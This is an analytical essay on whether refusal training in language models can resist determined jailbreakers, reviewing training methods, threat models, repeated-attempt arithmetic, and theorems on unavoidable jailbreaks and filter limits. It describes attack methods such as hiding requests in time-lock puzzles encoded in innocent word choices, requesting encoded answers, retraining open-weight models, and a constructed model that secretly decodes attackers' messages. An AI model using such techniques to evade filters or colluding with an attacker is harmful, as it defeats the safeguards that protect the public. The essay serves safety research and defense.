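# Can refusal training be robust against determined human attackers?

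## What refusal training does, and what it would mean for it to be robust

Refusal training teaches the language model underlying a chatbot to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. It comes late in the model's development. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and absorbs much of what the text contains, including dangerous chemistry. The developer then fine-tunes the model to follow instructions by training it further on a far smaller set of chosen examples. Learning to follow instructions does not teach the model to refuse any of them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested several popular instruction-following models of the time and found that they would sometimes comply with plainly malicious requests.

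### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is by imitation. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and mixes the pairs into the ordinary training examples. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to minimize −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th word of the wanted reply, and π is the probability the model gives that word given the request and the preceding words. The formula has no term for harm, and developers use the same one, with different examples, to teach a model to write a cake recipe.

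Refusal training can work with few examples. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 refusal-style examples to 20,000 general instructions, and a few hundred, about 3% of the mix, made the models much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb: with about 5% refusal pairs, a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Most of those prompts ask for something harmful outright, so the figure is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone trying to get around the refusal.

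Imitation only shows a model good replies, while reinforcement learning from human feedback also teaches it which replies are better than others. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the less harmful one, and a separate "preference model" learns to predict their picks. Training then rewards the chatbot for answers that the preference model scores highly. This usually takes tens of thousands of human judgements. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used an AI to make these comparisons instead. The model first drafted answers, criticised each against a principle from a short list, rewrote them and learned from the rewrites by imitation. Then, in a round of reinforcement learning, an AI judged pairs of answers by the same principles. With either method, the model learns what the judges prefer. In earlier work by the same company, Anthropic, the human judges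 had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused questions that were merely controversial.

Both of these methods use written rules to produce the training signal but don't train the model on the rules themselves, so it has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly. The developer gives a model the relevant safety policy, has it reason about the policy and answer, then deletes the policy from the record and trains the model on the rest, including the reasoning. This teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can read the policy. OpenAI presents the method partly as a defence against jailbreaks.

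With GPT-5, OpenAI also moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) criticize that approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* because the choice depends on what the user seems to intend. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied a set of pyrotechnic figures in response to a neutral request, but refused a request for the same figures that sounded slightly more suspicious. The newer training grades the answer rather than the request. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that points the user to something useful and permitted can still get a substantial one. A model trained this way still withholds the harmful part of an answer, so attackers still have a safeguard to defeat.

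### What the training leaves in place

All these methods change how a model tends to answer, and none is designed to delete what it learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined the internals of models they had trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. A few steps of further training restored a seemingly lost ability. Models trained on artificial tasks are very different from commercial chatbots, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes an active debate, since other researchers have found that fine-tuning can change a model more deeply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, nevertheless still describes safety training as a wrapper.

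Refusal training normally produces a model that withholds dangerous knowledge rather than one that lacks it. To build models that lacked such knowledge, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Those models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, whereas, according to the paper, attackers can consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps or fewer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone placed in the prompt.

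### Attackers and their access

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, unlike in the related problem of prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email to turn the model against its user. Some jailbreaks unlock only one request or a small group of them. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range, though testers define the term differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines it as a prompt that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on commercial models, reserves it for techniques that keep yielding accurate help through a harmful process with many steps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise the lack of a formal definition of "harmful", and researchers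 commonly let another language model decide what counts.

A determined attacker here means a skilled person who knows the defence, adapts to it and can try many times. Computer security has long assumed such an attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this assumption to language models and object to the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed list of jailbreaks that were written before the defence existed and so aren't tailored to it.

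What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. Someone who can only send prompts (black-box access), like any ordinary chatbot customer, types something, reads the reply and tries again. Some services also return the probabilities behind each word, which gives the attacker more detailed feedback. Someone who can see all the model's parameters (white-box access) can calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the answer, and use that to guide their search. Someone who can retrain the model doesn't need clever prompts. Researchers differ on whether to count retraining. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak defences, leaves it out, while Rando and colleagues include it among the threats defenders now face.

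Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so attackers can both inspect the whole model and retrain it. If the wrapper account is even roughly right, refusal training offers little protection in this case, and Davies reports much less progress on safeguards where attackers have access to the parameters. The remaining dispute is over whether refusal training can withstand attackers who can only send prompts.

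### The model and the system around it

Even then, it is easy to test the wrong thing, because a commercial chatbot usually combines a model with classifiers, separate AI systems that scan the traffic and block what they classify as harmful. In its account of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic lists training the model to decline as one of several safeguards, along with classifiers and later analysis of misuse. Anthropic also notes that users experience an over-cautious classifier as the model refusing, since the two look much alike from the outside.

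This confusion has already led to a public dispute. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company stressed its classifiers and its testing before release. If an attacker gets past the model's own refusal but a classifier still guards the dangerous material, whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on what the attack was meant to test. Rando and colleagues point out that anyone who studies a closed commercial product is studying a whole system, often without knowing its parts. When such a product resists attack for a long time, that is good news about the product, but it does not show that refusal training was the reason. Davies credits the recent gains to targeted spending, including on separate classifiers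 as well as extra training.

### Three things "robust" can mean

People who argue about whether refusal can be robust often mean different things by "robust". The strictest meaning is that no prompt, from anyone, ever succeeds. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this family of ideas as 1 − sup Risk(a, f), where f is the model, a is any attack that the definition allows, and "sup" means the highest risk that any of those attacks reaches. If risk means the chance of a harmful answer, one prompt that works every time brings the score to zero, even if every other prompt fails.

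Whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on which attacks the definition includes. Researchers studying attacks on image recognition usually limited the attacker to tiny changes in a given picture. Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit for chatbots, because a harmful answer is just as harmful whatever the prompt looked like. A perfectly robust chatbot would therefore have to withstand anything a person can type.

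A weaker property is that a successful attack takes more resources than attackers will commit. Much of ordinary security relies on this. Nobody has shown that the encryption protecting a bank transfer is unbreakable in principle, but breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues warn against making this comparison too readily, since a defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in a day is not hard to break in the cryptographer's sense. It might still deter people who are unwilling to spend that long.

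How much effort attackers will make depends on what they stand to gain. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, from July 2026, measures that gain against the tools an attacker already has. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner finds the flaw. The scale also separately grades how hard a technique is to obtain and how hard it is to use. That distinction matters for any claim about how much effort an attack takes, since one person can spend months finding a jailbreak and then post it where everyone else can easily get it.

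The last property is that the whole system prevents serious harm even when refusal fails. A classifier might stop the model's answer, the company might restrict who can reach the most dangerous abilities, or someone reviewing the logs might notice what is going on. Anthropic addresses all three properties in its June post. It says that making any model impervious to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", that its classifiers make jailbreaks very hard to produce, and that it relies on further layers for the ones that get through. These positions are consistent, and a single successful jailbreak refutes only the claim that a defense is perfect.

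A model that refuses everything would pass every version of the test. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant which answers "I don't know" to all questions would be harmless and "completely useless". The question therefore assumes a model worth using, and any gain in refusal has to be weighed against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A refusal rate on harmful prompts means little unless we also know how the same model treats harmless ones. When Bianchi and colleagues added too many safety examples, their models began to refuse questions that merely sounded bad, such as "How can I kill weeds?". Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, still describe this trade-off as a frequent result of safety training.

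### Why a small failure rate is not small

Suppose a useful model refuses a certain harmful request 99.9% of the time. Call the chance that a single try gets through p, so that p is 0.1%. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker reaches even odds after roughly 700 tries. To hold the risk over a thousand tries down to 1%, the developer would need p, the chance that a single try succeeds, to be about one in 100,000, which is a hundredth of this model's rate.

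Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how easily an ordinary test misses this. They tested Llama 2, a small, now old open-weight model, on 50 harmful requests. When they sent each request once, with no jailbreak, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times in unchanged wording, half of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as harmful according to a language model judge, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were. A cruder automatic check, which only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes, though some of the answers were gibberish. If every request had the same chance of success per try, the judge's result would imply a chance of about 0.7%, and a test that asks 50 questions once each would then record no successes seven times in ten. An attack success rate therefore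 has no clear meaning unless it is reported with the number of tries and the judge used.

The formula is only an approximation, and it can err in either direction. Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each try has a 0.2% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the other half. The average is again 0.1%, but after a thousand tries per request the attacker has succeeded on about 43% of the requests instead of 63%, and can never pass 50%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses this effect in real data, where averaging over unequal requests makes success climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The tries must also differ. If the model always gives the same reply to the same words, repeating a prompt doesn't improve the attacker's chances, which is why *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) treats a figure for many attempts as meaningful only when the attempts vary.

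Determined attackers, however, read each refusal and change their approach, so p tends to rise over successive tries and the formula understates their chances. If the company is monitoring the tries, it can close an account after the first fifty suspicious ones or block a technique once it recognises it, but nobody monitors tries against a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

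## Proofs that some prompt can always overcome trained refusal

A proof that every refusal-trained model has at least one prompt that defeats it would show that refusal training cannot be perfect, even if nobody had found the prompt. Since 2023, several researchers have published theorems that appear to provide such a proof. The theorems use very different mathematics, and some establish much less about real chatbots than their papers' titles suggest.

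### Bad behaviour as a hidden component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues gave an influential early proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They begin with a rule that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness or harmlessness. A model's behaviour score is the average score of the sentences it would write next. Safety training raises this average, and the attacker looks for a prompt that lowers it.

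A language model gives a probability to every possible text, and it learned those probabilities from many sources, some decent and some vile. Wolf and colleagues therefore write the model's distribution P as a weighted sum of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. It is as if the model imitates one of two authors and infers which one from the text so far. Safety training makes the bad author very unlikely at the start, so α is small.

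The theorem needs three more quantities. The first, γ, is a negative number that P₋'s average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The second, β, measures how different P₋ and P₊ are. When P₋ generates the text, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities averages at least β. The third, ε, is a margin of error. The attacker succeeds when the whole model's score falls below γ + ε, meaning it behaves almost as badly as P₋ would alone.

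Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a successful prompt exists with a length of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, where the logarithms are natural ones.

The proof relies mainly on Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is imitating the bad author are the starting odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). In a passage of k sentences written by P₋, each sentence adds more than β on average to the logarithm of that ratio, so the passage adds more than kβ on average. At least one passage must add at least the average, and the attacker uses that passage as the prompt. Shifting the odds also shifts the behaviour, because the score of the whole model differs from the score of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). Once P₊(s)/P₋(s) falls below αε/4, this difference is smaller than ε. The logarithm of 4/(αε) gives the three terms in the formula.

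### Why making bad behaviour rarer barely helps

Suppose ε is 0.01 and α is one in a million. The three logarithms are 13.8, 4.6 and 1.4, so a prompt of about 19.8/β sentences is enough. If the developer trains the model harder and makes the bad component a million times rarer, so that α is 10⁻¹², the prompt grows only to about 33.6/β sentences.

The developer gains so little because each sentence of the attacker's prompt multiplies the odds, so the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the developer's reduction. The attacker cancels a millionfold reduction by adding 13.8/β sentences, and the next millionfold reduction by adding the same number again. Wolf and colleagues put β between 5 and 20 for models in Meta's open-weight Llama family.

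| Starting weight of the bad component (α) | Sufficient prompt if β = 5 | Sufficient prompt if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 sentences | 1.0 sentence |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.7 sentences | 1.7 sentences |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 462 sentences | 115 sentences |

The probability in the last row is extremely small, yet the corresponding prompt would still fit in a book chapter. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but a company that wants its model to read long documents can't make the limit very tight.

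By the same arithmetic, having the model write n answers and releasing only the best-behaved one adds little protection, because the sufficient prompt grows by just (log n)/β sentences. Generating a thousand answers takes a thousand times as much computation but lengthens that prompt by only a third of a sentence to one and a half sentences. A protective instruction placed before the conversation works better, since the attacker's prompt then has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own refusals during a conversation also help a little. They become part of the text and shift the odds back towards P₊, so the attacker has to write more in total.

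Wolf and colleagues also suspect that training on human preferences may shorten the prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour, because it makes that behaviour more distinctive (a higher β) as well as rarer (a lower α). In their measurements, β was about five times larger for the safety-trained chatbot than for a model with only pretraining. By the formula, a safety-trained model with an α of 10⁻¹² and a β of 20 would need a prompt of 1.7 sentences, while a pretrained model with an α of 1% and a β of 4 would need 2.6. They leave this effect of training as an open conjecture.

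### Whether real models divide in this way

Any model's distribution can be split into two parts, so the split alone means little. The theorem depends on the conditions it places on P₋, which must still produce bad behavior after every possible prompt and stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when these conditions don't hold. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes each sentence independently, with a 0.1% chance that any given sentence is harmful. Harmful text has a non-zero probability, yet no prompt can make it more likely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model has no component that stays harmful from one sentence to the next. A chatbot that ignores its prompt would be useless, and an attacker could still get a harmful sentence out of this one by trying repeatedly. But the example shows that a small chance of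 harmful text isn't enough to make a model vulnerable in the way Wolf and colleagues describe, because harmful text must also make further harmful text more likely.

There is some evidence for the theory. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, then fed passages written by the copy to the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from the fitted values of α and β. A standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

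This evidence is indirect because the copy is only a stand-in for P₋. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows a natural way to extract the true component from a model, so its values for α and β are rough. The behaviours tested were also attitudes (disagreeableness and hostility to immigration), and a model can adopt a rude persona without explaining how to make a weapon. The score covers only the next sentence, so a model that starts to comply and then stops would count as defeated. The paper says that longer answers would require scoring larger blocks of text, with different values for α and β.

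A developer might also try to change the relationship between the two components instead of just shrinking α. If training included many badly behaved passages followed by good replies, those passages would no longer predict a bad reply. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it implies that the training would have to work for every passage a P₋ could write, or at least leave no persistent bad component behind.

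The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, because log 1/α is then infinite. Wolf and colleagues claim only that a process which reduces an undesired behaviour without removing it is unsafe. Ordinary language models give every word at least a tiny probability, so training is unlikely to make any particular harmful sentence strictly impossible, but a model can give such sentences some probability without containing a persistent P₋. Removing dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the pretraining data, also gets around the theorem, because the model may still contain P₋ and comply with harmful requests but has no accurate information to give. Nor does the theorem cover methods that alter the model's internal signals while it is running, which Wolf and colleagues recommend studying further.

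### Harmful answers that preference training leaves possible

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) analyzes whole answers rather than scoring one sentence at a time, which better suits an attacker who wants a full set of instructions. It divides each prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The paper assumes that the concept determines which answers are possible, while the query only changes how probable each one is.

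Their first theorem shows, unsurprisingly, that a model that imitates its pretraining text well will also imitate the harmful part of that text, unless that part is negligibly small. Their main theorem, which covers models after preference training, assumes that this training doesn't eliminate the harmful answers the model learned earlier.

Take a harmful concept with n possible answers, h of them harmful. For any prompt, the model spreads its probability over these n answers. Su and colleagues count the model as jailbroken if the harmful answers together receive at least some small probability p, since an attacker would then expect to get one within about 1/p tries. They also assume that the attacker can shift the probabilities by up to some distance r by rewording the query. Training has random elements, so one can ask how likely it is to produce a model that this attacker can jailbreak.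 The theorem puts that chance at no less than

1 − K(1 − Φ(a + r√(n − 1))),

where a = (h − 1 − (n − 1)p)/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve up to a given point. (These letters partly replace the paper's own, several of which mean something else in the work of Wolf and colleagues.) The factor K measures how tightly training packs its models into the safe region, meaning the region from which the attacker can't reach a jailbreak. It is the highest density of models found there, divided by the density one would get by spreading models evenly over all possible distributions.

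The idea behind the proof is geometric. When there are many possible answers, almost all probability distributions over them give the harmful answers a share of the probability roughly equal to their share of the answers. Only a tiny fraction of distributions give the harmful answers almost no probability, and an attacker can get harmful answers from any model whose distribution is not one of these.

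For example, suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, and p and r are both 0.1. Then a is zero and r√(n − 1) is about 3.16. If training scattered its models evenly, so that K is 1, the chance of a jailbreakable model would be at least 99.9%. If K is 1,000, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 22%. Once K passes roughly 1,280, the expression is negative and the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

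Refusal training is meant to concentrate models in that safe corner, so K should be enormous for a well-trained model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds as long as the trained models are not concentrated in an extremely safe area. They argue that current training falls short because there are so many ways to phrase a harmful answer and developers can write only so many safe ones. This argument is not conclusive, because a model can put 99.99% of its probability on a single refusal, however many harmful answers are possible. The theorem assumes that training has not made models extremely safe, which is what we want to find out, so Su and colleagues' label for it, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is too strong. They put it better in a short summary of the work, where they claim impossibility "under current RLHF-based safety alignment" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human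 feedback).

The more useful part of the paper is its diagnosis of why harmful answers survive. Preference training normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before this stage, so that it stays fluent and helpful. With the penalty in place, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(old probability) × exp(reward/penalty strength).

Training of this kind can make a harmful answer less likely, but it can't reduce the probability to zero if the old model gave that answer any probability at all. The exponential is always positive, however low the reward.

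Su and colleagues therefore change the penalty for harmful training requests. It now measures how far the new model is from the way the old model would answer a safer version of the request, which adds a sentence asking for an ethical response. The penalty then no longer preserves answers that the old model would never give to the safer version. On a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, this reduced the average attack success rate (the share of test cases that produced a harmful answer) from 42.0% to 37.0% on one standard set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The averages cover ten attack methods and plain requests. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

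These improvements are real but small. The change addresses the diagnosed problem but leaves the harmful region far from empty, and the most successful attack still worked in more than half of the cases on both sets. The results also depended on the wording of the added sentence and on which requests were changed. Three other wordings gave averages between 38.6% and 41.9% on the first set, and applying the change to all requests, including harmless ones, made the model slightly less safe than ordinary training did.

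### An argument from Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the broadest claim. It argues that no AI system of any design, present or future, can have a robust set of guardrails. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

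Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. He then introduces a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof. For a blocked prompt x, he considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n".

For any n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program of n bits or fewer outputs them. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for one of them. Then a program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts, and print the prompt it found. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it would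 print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. For large n, the checker therefore never confirms the statement for any blocked prompt, although it is true for infinitely many of them.

So far this is a sound use of a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" doesn't follow. The unprovable fact is about how short a program could print the prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether the policy will catch it. The proof even draws the prompt x from the set that the policy already blocks. A policy that blocks every prompt meets all the conditions of the theorem, yet no prompt evades it. Such a policy is useless, but the proof doesn't require the policy to be useful.

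Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length and so have a finite number of possible prompts. The argument for this version is even weaker. In one of its two cases, the statement about short programs is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm a falsehood as satisfying the theorem. A complete list of forbidden prompts could in principle protect a finite system, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand fragments each, and Vassilev rightly observes that no organisation has the resources to go through them all.

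Other work that applies mathematical logic to AI safety finds limits on what people can verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem and Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The paper concludes that a system may be safe even if no proof of its safety exists within a given formal framework. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result, which is compatible with a rulebook that certifies some safe programs and no unsafe ones. These limits don't imply that every model has a jailbreak. If anything, they allow for a robust model whose robustness nobody can prove.

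Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing than the formal one. He points out that a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The words alone may not reveal which, so a rule strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the student. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on Gödel either, is that developers should keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules, because the theorem gives attackers no method for finding prompts that work and each update makes old prompts less reliable.

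### Theorems about the network itself

Two newer results start from the architecture of language models. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that networks built like GPT are almost always surjective, meaning that for every possible output, some input produces it. The exceptions have zero volume among all possible parameter settings, so a training process with some randomness, including safety training, has essentially no chance of reaching one.

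The core of the proof shows that a typical layer in such a network can produce any chosen output y. The layer takes a list of numbers x, rescales it to a standard size, computes a correction from the rescaled version, and adds the correction to x. Because of the rescaling, the correction can never exceed some fixed size. To produce y, the layer needs an input x that equals y minus x's own correction. The rule "subtract x's correction from y" always gives a point inside a ball of a certain radius. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input. A stack of layers can also produce any output if every layer in it can.

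The proof lets the attacker feed any numbers into the first layer, but a person at a keyboard can only choose words, each of which the model converts into a fixed list of numbers. The proof also treats the output as numbers read off the last layer all at once, whereas a chatbot writes its reply word by word. Jiang and Haghtalab state that for these reasons their theorems do not directly apply to attacks by prompting. A simple counting argument supports them. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it can't produce every 200-word reply from 100-word prompts, because there are far more such replies than prompts.

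The outputs also probably wouldn't help an attacker, because an attacker who has to encode the dangerous answer in the prompt must already have it. Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2, a model from 2019, to produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025. The sentence can't have been in the model's training data, so the experimenters must have supplied it in disguised form through the input. They note that even a function that just returns its input unchanged is surjective.

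*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) looks instead at the conflict between safety and usefulness. One of its theorems shows that no setting of the parameters can make a certain analytic function inside the model match one target exactly on a region of harmful inputs and a different target exactly on a region of harmless ones. Analytic functions are so smooth that if two of them agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere connected to it. A function that exactly matched the target for harmful inputs would therefore have to follow the same formula on the harmless region too.

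The theorem only rules out a model that matches both targets exactly. A model might still come extremely close to both, and the theorem sets no limit on how close. For example, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏˣ) is analytic, and when k is large it is almost 0 for negative x and almost 1 for positive x, but it never reaches either value. As with surjectivity, the theorem also deals with regions of continuous inputs, while typed prompts are separate points.

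### A prompt that exists and a prompt that someone can find

Even a correct proof that a jailbreak exists does not show that a person could find it. Every password-protected account can be opened by a short string of characters, but a random password of 20 keyboard characters is hard to guess because it is one of about 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities. The formula of Wolf and colleagues gives the length of a prompt in sentences, not the number of attempts needed to find one.

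Wolf and colleagues narrow this gap in an appendix. They prove that most passages by the bad author will work if they are long enough and there is a limit on how much the evidence in each sentence varies. They also estimated this variation for Llama 2. With their estimates, an α of one in a million and an ε of 0.01, at least nine in ten passages of more than five sentences should succeed, so an attacker who could get text from P₋ would need very little searching to find one that works.

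But no one has access to P₋. The experiment used a retrained copy of the same model instead, and making one requires the model's parameters. This is easy with an open-weight model, but then the attacker doesn't need a prompt anyway. To attack a closed commercial model, the attacker would have to build a substitute for P₋ from some other model and hope the two are similar enough, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

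How much effort an attack takes therefore has to be measured. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that published attack methods largely succeed in their original settings but differ substantially in how much computation they use and how natural their prompts look. It proposes comparing them under fixed limits on both. Developers would like a proof that finding a jailbreak takes more computation than anyone has. None of these papers provides one, and none rules one out for a closed model.

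The prompts in the proof by Wolf and colleagues work because the bad author is far more likely than the good one to write them, so they tend to look like bad text. A defender could use a separate filter to detect such text, although *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves limits on filters as well.

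## Proofs about input filters and about harmful tasks split into harmless parts

Because a model's refusal can fail, companies also screen prompts and answers with classifiers and other filters. Several proofs published since 2023 show that filters have limits too, even though their much narrower job might seem to make them easier to secure than a chatbot. Most of these limits apply only to filters of a particular kind.

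### Filters that are cheaper to run than the model

A company runs its filter on every message, so it wants the filter to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and four colleagues, proves that this difference can let harmful requests past the filter. An attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

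The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages that nobody can read until later. One kind starts with a number n that is the product of two large secret primes. To unlock the message, the reader takes a random number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Cryptographers assume that the reader has to do the squarings one after another, even with many processors. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications, even when t is a billion. A quantum computer could factor n, but newer puzzles should resist quantum computers too.

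A long string of random digits would look odd in a prompt, so Ball and colleagues also disguise the puzzle. Any program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices between possible next words. They replace those choices with the digits of the puzzle, which look just as random. The prompt then reads like an innocent one, and a fast filter that could distinguish the two would break the cryptography. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.

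The main theorem states that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model and a way of attacking it such that a filter cannot separate the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing power and rest on more common assumptions. One relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the other on public-key encryption. In both, the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's hidden messages, so it is in effect working with the attacker.

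The theorem is limited by the phrase "there is a model". Ball and colleagues construct a model for the purpose and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that any commercial chatbot decodes messages hidden in its users' choice of words. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result. The theorem rules out a general method of building filters that use less computing power than the model, where the method must work for every model without using its internals. Real filters do use less computing power than the models they protect, though, and Quanta Magazine reports an experiment from October 2025 in which the filters of several commercial chatbots missed harmful requests that the larger models could decode.

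A company could close the gap by making the filter as capable as the model, but it would then lose the compute savings and have to make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy. The theorem treats the model as fixed and untrusted, but a company that trains its own model can also use refusal training to teach it to decline a harmful request once it has decoded it. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep refusal training and not rely only on filters that use less compute than the model.

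The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter on the answers, because an answer in plain language contains no puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

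None of these theorems covers classifiers that read the model's internal signals. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tries to extend the cryptographic argument to such classifiers, but leaves the step from outside access to inside access as a conjecture.

### Judging an answer by what it means

An attacker might also ask the model to encode its answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter that sees only the answer can then rule out harmful answers only by blocking every answer. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that an encoded harmful answer is still harmful if the recipient can decode it. Any innocent-looking answer could therefore be an encoded harmful one. This holds even when answers have a maximum length, as they do in real systems. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that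 reads the prompt and the answer together, since the prompt may reveal the code.

The same paper argues that judging content by its meaning is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can judge every case correctly. The argument applies Rice's theorem, a limit on predicting how programs behave, to answers that contain computer programs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give an exact condition for when a perfect filter is possible. If a model can produce every finite string of text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action does not, so every filter for that ban makes infinitely many mistakes.

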